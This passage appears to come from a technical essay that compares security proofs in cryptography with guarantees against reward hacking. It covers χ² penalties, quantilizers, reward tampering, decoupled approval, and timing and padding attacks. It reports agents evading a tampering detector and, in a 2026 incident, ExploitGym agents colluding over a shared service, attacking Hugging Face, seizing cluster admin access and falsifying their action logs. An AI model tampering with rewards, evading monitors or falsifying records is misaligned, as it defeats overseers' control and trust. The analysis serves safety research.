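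A negative bound does not predict a loss. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the true gain would be r times the proxy gain, or 1.58σ for the top 10 percent and 2.40σ for the top 1 percent. But the theorem covers every true reward with the given correlation, including some for which the highest-scoring answers are bad. The top 1 percent of answers affect the correlation so little that they can be, on average, 1.78σ worse than a typical answer while r stays at 0.9.

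The divergence also grows quickly with the length of an answer. Suppose the new policy differs from the base policy by a χ² of only 0.01 per word. The quantity 1 + χ² multiplies from word to word, so after 1,000 words it is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. With r = 0.9, the proxy gain would have to exceed 63 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

### Results in five environments

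Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. Nobody can compute χ² exactly in a large environment, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimates χ² from its output. They compared this method with the usual remedy for language models, a penalty on the *KL divergence* between the policies' action probabilities. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of how much more likely each choice is under the new policy than under the base policy.

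The traffic simulator was one of five test environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy prioritizes the price of the insulin. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to the robot. In the fifth environment, a language model is trained on a learned reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs; higher is better.

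| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

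Every proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty always led to reward hacking. With the χ² penalty on occupancy, the median true reward was higher than the base policy's in all five environments. The KL penalty on actions produced almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulators.

Penalties on actions can fail because small changes in action probabilities add up over many steps. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1 percent chance of moving permanently to a bad one. Raising that chance to 2 percent hardly changes the action probabilities, but with a discount factor of 0.99, it raises the share of time in the bad state from a half to two thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues used an environment of this kind to prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities, including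 KL and χ², can guarantee that a higher penalised score means a higher true value. Divergences over actions and over occupancy coincide for a language model that writes one answer and stops, but they generally differ for an agent that runs commands and responds to their output.

The table shows what the method can do under favourable conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which designers could not do in practice. In the language-model case, the "true reward" was itself a learned reward model, with 8 billion parameters against the proxy's 70 million. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it for comparison, because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation. They also had another language model compare the trained model's answers with the base policy's. With the χ² penalty, the trained model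 won between 52 and 54 percent of the comparisons in every run. With the KL penalty, the median was similar, but in one run the trained model won 12 percent.

### Limits on harm, and the trouble with KL

The policy that keeps the top 10 percent of a base policy's outputs is a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). Taylor's guarantee needs no correlation. Let c be any cost that is never negative, known or unknown. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

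expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy.

If the base policy causes an accident once in a million outputs, then sampling from the top 10 percent by proxy score causes one at most once in 100,000. This holds even if the proxy gives accidents high scores. The theorem does not guarantee any benefit, and it is only as reassuring as the base policy's own record. The guarantee also weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each step separately. After ten steps with q = 0.1, the bound is 10 billion times the base policy's accident rate. Quantilizing whole plans instead keeps the factor at 10, but the designers then have to draw whole plans from the base policy and score them.

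A KL penalty sets no such ceiling on individual outputs, because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially. If they are, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, with no more true reward than the base policy.

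For example, suppose that under the base policy the proxy score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. Scores above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new policy produces one of them 0.1 percent of the time and otherwise copies the base policy. This raises the average score by about 1,500, but the KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.03. If the scores had been normally distributed, a divergence of that size could have raised the average by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the huge scores are errors and the outputs behind them are ordinary, the true value has not changed.

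The χ² divergence of the same policy is about 10¹², so a χ² penalty would rule it out. The difference between the KL and χ² penalties matters less if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward under those conditions. They measured the tails of some openly available reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward might differ.

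### Optimising for the worst true reward

If the true reward could be any function with the right correlation, one can look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solved the inner half of this problem exactly. For a given policy, the lowest true gain that any such reward allows is

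r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This sharpens the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues only slightly in the worked example, raising the guarantee for the top 10 percent from 0.50 to 0.52 and the figure for the top 1 percent from −1.86 to −1.78. It does not extend the guarantee to any new policy, because the two bounds become positive at exactly the same point.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the new bound in the same five environments and compared them with policies trained by the earlier method. The table shows the lowest true gain, in standard deviations, that each policy's behaviour allows at the correlation used in training.

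| Environment | Correlation used | Earlier method | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method is better throughout, but no entry is positive, so neither method produced a policy with a guaranteed improvement. The base policy would have scored 0 in every row, so training also failed to reach the maximum it was meant to find. If anything, the figures are too high, because they leave out states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily low. Measured by the true reward, the policies from the worst-case method did beat the base policy in all five environments. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from testing, not from the theorem.

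Assuming more about the true reward can give a stronger guarantee. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown, non-negative weights. This rules out many of the stranger possibilities, and the guaranteed gain became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the features came from the proxies, which lacked commuting time and political cost. When they recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

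### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, avoid the correlation by correcting the proxy during training. In each round, their method trains a policy on the current reward and shows people pairs of *trajectories* (complete records of what an agent did), one from this policy and one from a trusted reference policy. It then learns a correction that makes the reward agree with people's preferences. Where the original proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors corrections that lower the reward of the worse trajectory, since most known cases of hacking involve a proxy that gives too much reward for something.

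Their Theorem 4.3 guarantees that if a round leaves the policy unchanged, that policy's true value is at least as high as the reference policy's. The theorem assumes that people compare trajectories without error by *regret*, which is how far the choices in a trajectory fell short of the best possible ones. It also assumes that they have compared every trajectory the policy can produce with every one the reference policy can produce, and that the corrected reward fits all their answers.

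Under these assumptions, the policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so by that reward none of its trajectories has any regret, and none ranks below a trajectory of the reference policy. The corrected reward's rankings agree with the people's, so people don't rank any of the policy's trajectories below the reference policy's either. Each of the policy's trajectories therefore has at most as much true regret as each of the reference policy's. A policy's average regret equals the gap between its value and the best possible value, so the policy's true value is at least as high as the reference policy's.

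The assumptions are hard to satisfy. An episode in the pandemic simulator has 192 steps with three possible actions each, so a policy that gives every action some chance can produce more than 10⁹¹ sequences of actions, all of which would need to be compared. Judging regret also requires knowing what the best choices would have been. And the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

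In the experiments, simulated people compared total true rewards instead of regret, with some random error. The method still beat the reference policy in all four environments (traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomatoes) and, within the number of comparisons allowed, matched or beat every alternative tested. In the glucose simulator, however, reward hacking returned when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repairs, and the true reward eventually got worse.

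Another theorem in the paper demands less of the people, allowing them to make random errors of a known form. Its bound on the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round tends to 0. The theorem requires the true value of a trajectory to be a weighted sum of known features, and it requires the method to search deliberately for informative comparisons. That search is impractical in large environments, and the version used in the experiments omits it.

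### Loose reductions in cryptography

Cryptographers are used to theorems that are correct but guarantee too little. A reduction turns an attack on a scheme into a solution to a hard problem, but the solution may take much longer than the attack or succeed much less often. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, call the combined factor the *tightness gap*. If the gap is 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme is no more than 2⁴⁰ times easier than solving the problem.

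Full Domain Hash, a simple digital signature scheme, shows how such a gap arises. The scheme uses a function f that anyone can compute but only the signer can reverse. To sign a message, the signer computes its hash, a scrambled value that stands in for the message, and reverses f on it. Anyone can check the signature by applying f. Suppose someone wants to use a program that forges signatures to reverse f on a given number y. The proof treats the hash function as random, which lets this person choose the hash values that the forger sees. They present y as the hash of one message, and the attempt succeeds only if the forger signs that message. If the forger looks at 2⁶⁰ hash values, this happens about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts. For signatures based on RSA, a common choice of f, Jean-Sébastien Coron later reduced the loss factor to the number of genuine signatures that the forger has obtained,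 which might be 2³⁰.

Suppose reversing f takes 2⁸⁰ steps, which cryptographers call 80-bit security. With a loss factor of 2³⁰, the proof guarantees only that a forger needs 2⁵⁰ steps. At a billion steps per second, 2⁸⁰ steps take 38 million years and 2⁵⁰ take 13 days.

The theorem alone doesn't show whether the gap reflects a clumsy proof or a real weakness. Koblitz and Menezes list several possibilities: somebody may find a tighter proof, a stronger assumption may close the gap, there may be convincing informal reasons to ignore it, or an attack may exploit it. In *Another Look at Tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2011) found a case where ignoring the gap was a mistake. They studied message authentication codes, short tags computed with a secret key that show who sent a message. A natural proof for a system with many users gives a guarantee that is weaker by a factor equal to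 the number of users. An attacker can exploit this by collecting every user's tag for the same message and guessing keys, because each guess tests all the users at once. With 80-bit keys and a million users, the attacker can expect to find somebody's key after about 2⁶⁰ guesses instead of 2⁸⁰.

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues leaves the same question open. When the bound is negative, the new policy may still be excellent, as it would be if the rewards in the worked example followed a joint normal distribution, or it may be as bad as the bound allows, like the boat that circles forever, whose true loss of 0.33σ matches the bound to two decimal places. A cryptographer can make up for a loss factor of 2³⁰ by choosing a longer key, so that reversing f takes 2¹¹⁰ steps, but a developer has no setting that directly raises a correlation. In the worked example, a developer who wants to keep the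 top 0.1 percent of answers instead of the top 10 percent needs a correlation above 0.994 instead of 0.81.

### Who can measure the correlation?

All the bounds based on r require knowing r, which depends on the true reward, and the true reward is unavailable by assumption. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor the earlier one has a principled way of choosing r. Both groups treated r as a setting to tune rather than a quantity to measure. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case, which was 0.3 for the traffic simulator. The penalty that worked best for Laidlaw and colleagues in the same simulator corresponds, by their formula, to a correlation of 0.98.

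The choice of r has large effects. In the traffic simulator, Liu and colleagues' method beat the base policy at r = 0.4 (a true reward of −733 against −1,004) but fell below it at r = 0.5 (−1,034). In the tomato world, the method's true reward was 8.2 at r = 0.4 and 0.2 at r = 0.7, against 6.0 for the base policy. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the two results below the base policy are cases of reward hacking, which the method was meant to prevent.

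Designers who can judge individual outputs could estimate r from a sample, as Liu and colleagues suggest. If 100 labelled answers show a correlation of 0.9, the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. At the lower end, the guaranteed gain for the top 10 percent of answers falls from 0.50σ to 0.23σ. With only 20 labelled answers, the interval extends down to 0.76, which is too low to guarantee any gain.

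But the standard interval assumes that the two rewards follow roughly a joint normal distribution. If designers knew that, they could predict the true gain directly and would hardly need a worst-case theorem. The theorem is for cases in which rare outputs might behave differently, and a small sample provides the least information about those. Suppose one answer in 1,000 lowers the true reward by 100 times the standard deviation among the other answers, and the proxy does not register the damage. These rare answers dominate the variance of the true reward and pull the real correlation down from 0.9 to 0.27. A sample of 100 answers would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the estimated correlation would then still be near 0.9. To rule this out, the designers have to label thousands of the base policy's outputs or find some other reason to believe it never does such damage.

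## Channels the model leaves out: timing attacks and reward tampering

Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. both treat the proxy reward as a fixed function of what the agent does. On a real computer, a program calculates the reward, stores it and passes it to the learning algorithm, and an agent that can run commands may be able to interfere with any of these steps. A theorem about two fixed rewards does not cover an agent that changes one of them. Security proofs had a similar gap. They described a decryption program's input and output messages, but not what else an outsider can observe while it runs.

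### How running time reveals a key

Several common schemes, including RSA, decrypt or sign by raising a number y to a secret power x and keeping the remainder after division by a public number n. A simple program for this goes through the binary digits of x from left to right. It multiplies its running result by y if the digit is 1 and skips this step if the digit is 0, then squares the result before moving on to the next digit. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, it computes y, y², y³, y⁶, y¹² and finally y¹³.

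Each 1 costs an extra multiplication, so the total time gives away roughly how many 1s the key contains. That alone is of little use to an attacker. In 1996, however, Paul Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed how to find the entire key, using the fact that some numbers take slightly longer to multiply than others. The attacker records many values of y, with the time that the victim's computer took for each, and then finds the digits one by one:

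1. The attacker already knows the first few digits, and so can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point for every y.
2. For each y, the attacker works out how long the next multiplication would take.
3. If the next digit is 1, the victim's computer really did these multiplications, so the values of y with a slow one have longer total times on average. If the digit is 0, there is no such connection.
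4. The attacker moves on to the following digit and uses the same timings again.

A wrong guess soon becomes apparent, because the attacker is then predicting times for the wrong numbers and the predictions stop matching the measurements.

The timing differences are tiny. On the computer Kocher used, the whole calculation with a 256-digit key took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 millionths of a second. The standard deviation for a single multiplication was only 12 millionths. Yet with 250 timings, the correct guess about a step fitted the data better than an incorrect one in 88.5 percent of trials. The number of timings needed grows only in proportion to the length of the key.

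Kocher's timing attack leaves the security proofs intact. A reduction has to supply everything the attacking program takes as input. It can produce ciphertexts without knowing the key, but it can't produce the running times of a computer that uses the key, so Kocher's attack can't serve as the attacking program. The theorem covers attackers who can't measure running times, and the scheme is as secure against them as before.

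Kocher considered adding random delays, but these only force the attacker to collect more data. If 1,000 timings are enough against a program whose running time varies by 10 milliseconds, adding delays that vary by a full second raises the number needed to 10 million, which is a poor safety margin in cryptography. *Blinding* works better. The program multiplies each y by a secret random number before the calculation and cancels the effect afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers the computer is multiplying and cannot carry out the first step. Kocher noted that blinding still does not provably prevent timing attacks, since somebody could design a program whose running times reveal the digits directly.

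### Error messages

An attacker doesn't need to time the computer if its replies differ. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked the form of RSA encryption that secure web servers then used. Before encrypting a message, the sender put it into a standard format with fixed opening bytes, and many servers returned an error if a decrypted message lacked this format. With RSA, anyone can multiply an encrypted message by a number of their choice without decrypting it. An attacker who had intercepted a ciphertext could therefore send the server altered versions and learn from each reply whether the product began with the right bytes. Each acceptance narrowed the range in which the original message could lie, and about a million queries were enough to recover it.

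That format had no security proof against such queries, but its successor in the standard, OAEP, has one. If its hash functions behave like perfectly random functions and RSA is hard to reverse, an attacker who can have any other ciphertext decrypted still learns nothing about the target. In the proof, every malformed ciphertext produces the same answer, "invalid". James Manger pointed out in 2001 that a program following the published standard could reject a ciphertext either early, if the decrypted number was too large, or later, if an integrity check failed. An attacker who can tell the two apart, from the error message or the response time, learns whether a number of their choosing lies above or below a threshold. Each reply roughly halves the remaining range, so decrypting a ciphertext made with a 1,024-bit key takes little more than 1,000 queries. Despite its proof, OAEP could be broken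 with about a thousandth as many queries as the older format.

### Proofs that include the leak

Cryptographers responded by adding the channel to the model. In *constant-time programming*, secrets must not affect which instructions a program executes or which memory addresses it uses, and must not be inputs to any instruction whose duration depends on its inputs. To raise y to a secret power, a constant-time program always does the multiplication, then selects the new or the old result by arithmetic, for example as b × new + (1 − b) × old, where b is the secret digit. Always multiplying is not enough, as Kocher warned, because the duration of later steps still depends on the numbers involved, so each multiplication must also take a fixed time.

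In this model, the attacker sees the program's *trace*, which is the list of instructions executed and addresses used. The program is constant-time if

trace(p, k) = trace(p, k′)

for every public input p and every two keys k and k′. This property repairs the reduction. Whoever runs the reduction does not have the real key, but can produce the correct trace by running the program with any key at all. The original theorem then extends to attackers who see the trace.

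A guarantee of equal traces does not extend to running time, as Yingchen Wang, Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* (2022). Many modern processors lower their clock frequency when they draw too much power, and the power they draw depends slightly on the data they process, so two runs with identical traces can take different amounts of time. The researchers used this to extract complete keys, over a network, from constant-time implementations of an encryption scheme called SIKE, even though the traces were equal, as the programmers intended. Kocher had noted in 1996 that power consumption might still leak information about a program that always replied after a fixed delay.

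### Rewards that the agent can corrupt

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding assumption is that the policy cannot affect how the reward reaches the learner. When the boat circled in the lagoon, the game counted its points correctly. If the agent had edited the score instead, that would have been *reward tampering*, reward hacking that changes how the reward is computed or delivered.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model both cases by adding one component to the MDP, a corruption function C. In each state s, it turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes:

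observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s)).

In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward of 1 there, whatever the true reward is.

Their Theorem 11 is a "no free lunch" result. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's (regret is the shortfall in true reward from the best policy). The proof pairs each possible world with another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is changed so that the agent observes the same thing in both.

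For example, suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for each. In one world, the true reward is 0 for showering and 1 for baking; in another, these are reversed. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it cannot tell which one it is in. If it spends a share f of its time in the shower, it loses an average of f per step in the first world and 1 − f in the second, so it loses at least a half per step in one of them.

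Limiting the corruption does not rule out large losses. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have a high true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also considered an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the expected true reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence. With as few as two corrupt states among 100 doubtful ones, such an agent can still lose 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1. The agent can observe a state's reward only from that state, so if a corrupt state appears to be the best one, no other observation contradicts it.

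The remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which tells the agent about states other than the one it is in, as when a person evaluates a recorded situation later. If at most q states corrupt what the agent observes there, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from at least 2q + 1 others, because a majority of the reports must be correct. With two corrupt states, observing from five states is enough. Observing from one is also enough if the designers know that state is safe. This protects against a sensor that is faulty in a particular place, but it assumes that nothing corrupts most of the reports at once. An agent that could edit the records of all five observations, or a supervisor who made the same mistake every time, would defeat the majority vote.

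### Judging plans by the present reward function

Designers can also try to remove the agent's reason for tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such reasons with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something in order to raise its reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. Such a chain does not prove that the agent has a reason, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

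In their example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two switches that change the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

Let Θₜ be the reward function installed at step t and Sₜ the state at that step. A standard agent tries to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). This scores each future state by the function installed at that step, so the agent gains by installing one that gives higher rewards. With *current-reward optimisation*, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at step k instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). It scores all future states by the function installed at step k, so rewriting the function for later steps does not raise the sum.

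If an agent's reward function is changed, its later actions will follow the new one. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present function, even from the user, unlike an agent that plans as though it will always pursue its present function.

| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
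| Current reward, foresees that its aim may change | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignores that its aim may change | Leaves the switches alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

Only the last agent does what the user wants, and the price is that it won't protect its reward function from accidents either.

Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no incentive to influence the reward function if two conditions hold. First, the function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Second, it must score states of the world without regard to which function is installed at the time. The first condition fails if, for example, people can inspect the function and cooperate more readily with an agent whose aims they like. The agent could then gain by changing the function.

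Current-reward optimisation closes the channel through future versions of the reward function. It assumes that the function's inputs are accurate, and the paper treats inaccurate inputs as a separate problem. An agent that covers a camera, for example, leaves the reward function untouched but feeds it false information. The result also applies only to an agent that chooses its plans by the stated formula, whereas an ordinary training algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour earned a high reward.

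In another of the paper's designs, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that reward function. The agent has no incentive to manipulate the user, because the manipulation would not have happened under the harmless policy. But it may still have an incentive to learn what the user wishes, and the theorem doesn't rule out unpleasant ways of doing so, such as forceful interrogation.

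### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed the training algorithm. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next score. At each step the algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely, depending on the score the algorithm receives.

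The guarantee requires the tampering to be *additive and query-independent*, meaning that it may add any amount to the approval the algorithm receives, but the amount must not depend on which action the supervisor was evaluating (the query). Let δ be the true approval of the query k, c the amount added, and π(k) the probability of k under the policy. A standard policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy in proportion to (δ + c) × ∇log π(k), where ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. Because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k, the average of c × ∇log π(k) is the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k). The second average is always 0 because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. The tampering therefore has no effect on the average change to the policy.

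A two-action example illustrates the condition. The supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and the policy currently chooses each half the time. The table shows the average number the learner receives for each action.

| Training and effect of tampering | Working | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1 | 0 |
| Standard; adds 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled; adds 10 to every number | 6 | 5 |
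| Decoupled; replaces every number with 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Decoupled; adds 10 only to numbers about tampering | 1 | 5 |

In the second row, training reinforces tampering. In the third, both numbers are too high, but working keeps its lead of 1. The fourth row violates the condition. Working still leads there, but by less, and its lead would disappear if the agent always tampered. In the last row, the protection fails because the tampering favours a particular answer.

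The condition requires that the corruption not depend on the query, much as the constant-time property requires that a program's trace not depend on the key.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door the agent can unlock is worth 10. The supervisor was a network trained beforehand on the true reward, and it did nothing to discourage tampering.

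| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward by a secure route | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over standard training came from ordinary approval, without decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval maximise only the next number, so they have no reason to look for chances to tamper, and they moved the blocks only when they came across them.

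The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and the agent lost reward whenever the detector flagged it. The detector caught every case of tampering by a separate agent that had already learned to tamper. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. The test on the separate agent, which had never had a reason to evade the detector, did not reveal this weakness.

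Decoupled approval prevents an action from inflating its own approval score. It assumes that the agent can't alter the record of which action the supervisor was evaluating, change the supervisor's opinion of particular actions, or access the learning algorithm. It also assumes that the supervisor can foresee the consequences of each action.

### Writing the tampering into the state

The state of an MDP can contain anything, including the memory of the computer that stores the reward, so theorems about fixed rewards can also cover reward tampering. The corrupted-reward model already works this way. The observed reward is then an ordinary function of the state, and tampering is another way to reach states with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. This approach is mathematically sound, but enlarging the state has a drawback.

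When an agent can tamper with its reward, designers can no longer choose the whole proxy, because they decide how points are awarded only while the score counter is intact. The boat race became safe when racing earned 11 points and circling earned 1. But suppose the boat has a third option at the fork, which is to break into the score counter, add 100 points and return to the fork a step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, doing this forever is worth 1,000 points. Raising the reward for racing to 1,001 points would not help for long, because an agent that can add 100 points can presumably add a million.

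Guarantees that hold close to a base policy handle tampering better. If the base policy never tampers, any policy that does has an infinite χ² divergence from it, so a training method that maximised Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would never choose such a policy. In practice, the method uses records of behaviour to estimate the divergence, so those records have to show the part of the computer where the tampering happens. A quantilizer does not need a description of the state, and its limit on accidents applies equally to tampering, as long as nothing interferes with the scoring and sampling.

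The theorems that rely on a description of the state need it to be complete. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. Anybody modelling that game as an MDP would include the characters' positions but probably not the possibility of reprogramming the console. They would find it as hard to list every route as did the cryptographers who had considered instructions and memory addresses but not clock frequency. Even a complete description would not show which changes count as tampering. Somebody has to mark part of the state as the reward function and specify when it is working as intended.

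### The OpenAI evaluation incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they all shared an internal service for installing software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

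METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the messages came from this group. The agents had worked out how to obtain the secret strings without solving the tasks, but after reading the published description of the benchmark, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained no points or anything else from the attack.

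METR's inquiry covered events up to 13 July. OpenAI found that over the following days agents turned back to its networks, and by 19 July they had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day prompted an investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

The agents were trying to influence an evaluation score rather than a reward used in training, but similar behaviour had appeared in training. OpenAI found that during one training run for the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In May, agents in training had also started using the package service to communicate. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the messages. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate through it.

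A proof that assumed each agent was alone in its environment would not have covered the shared service, just as the OAEP proof did not cover the second error message. Bounds that depend on a base policy's accident rate could also fail here, because a rate measured among isolated agents may not hold once they can share what they have learned.

Some of the behaviour also falls outside the incentive analyses. METR found that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. Falsifying a record corrupts the scorer's input, which current-reward optimisation does not prevent. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, whereas the causal diagrams assume that each agent acts only to raise its own reward.

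The agents' efforts to learn how the scorer worked matter most for decoupled approval, because an agent that knows how a grader works can more easily tamper in favour of particular answers, which is the case the theorem excludes. Cryptographers normally assume, as Kocher did, that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. To cover agents like these, a guarantee against tampering must likewise assume that the agent knows the grading code.

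## Assumptions about the environment

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to servers and control them remotely. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) reports that SSH's encryption was insecure, proposes several small changes, and proves that the changed versions keep messages secret and intact. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) describes an attack that recovered pieces of encrypted text from a widely used SSH server. The attack would also work against one of the versions covered by the proof.

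An SSH message begins with a 32-bit number that gives its length, and SSH encrypts this number along with the rest. The server has to decrypt the first block of a message (16 bytes, with the AES cipher) before it knows how much more data to wait for. Only when everything has arrived can it check the authentication code at the end, which exposes forgeries. In the mode that SSH used by default, a receiver decrypts by the rule

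text block = previous encrypted block ⊕ D(encrypted block),

where D is decryption with the secret key and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from the network and sends it to the server as the first block of a new message.
2. The server decrypts it and reads the first 32 bits as a length. They differ from the original text, because the block now follows a different encrypted block. But the attacker has seen both of those preceding blocks, and can convert one result into the other.
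3. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time. Once the server has as much as the supposed length requires, it checks the authentication code, finds it wrong and closes the connection.
4. The amount of data sent reveals the length, and with it the first 32 bits of the original block.

Against a server that accepted any length, this would always succeed, but it would need about 2 gigabytes of random data on average. OpenSSH, the most popular implementation, rejected lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes and lengths that did not fit a whole number of blocks. A random number passes the first check with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴ and both checks with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸. So the attacker learns 14 bits of text about once in 16,000 attempts and 32 bits about once in 262,000. Guessing 14 bits would succeed equally often, but the guesser would not know when. Guessing 32 bits would succeed 16,000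 times less often than the attack.

A failed attempt ends the connection, but if a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time, about 16,400 connections are enough to recover 32 bits of the password. In tests by Albrecht and colleagues, the 14-bit attack succeeded against an unmodified server. The 32-bit attack succeeded only after they altered the server so that more lengths passed the first check.

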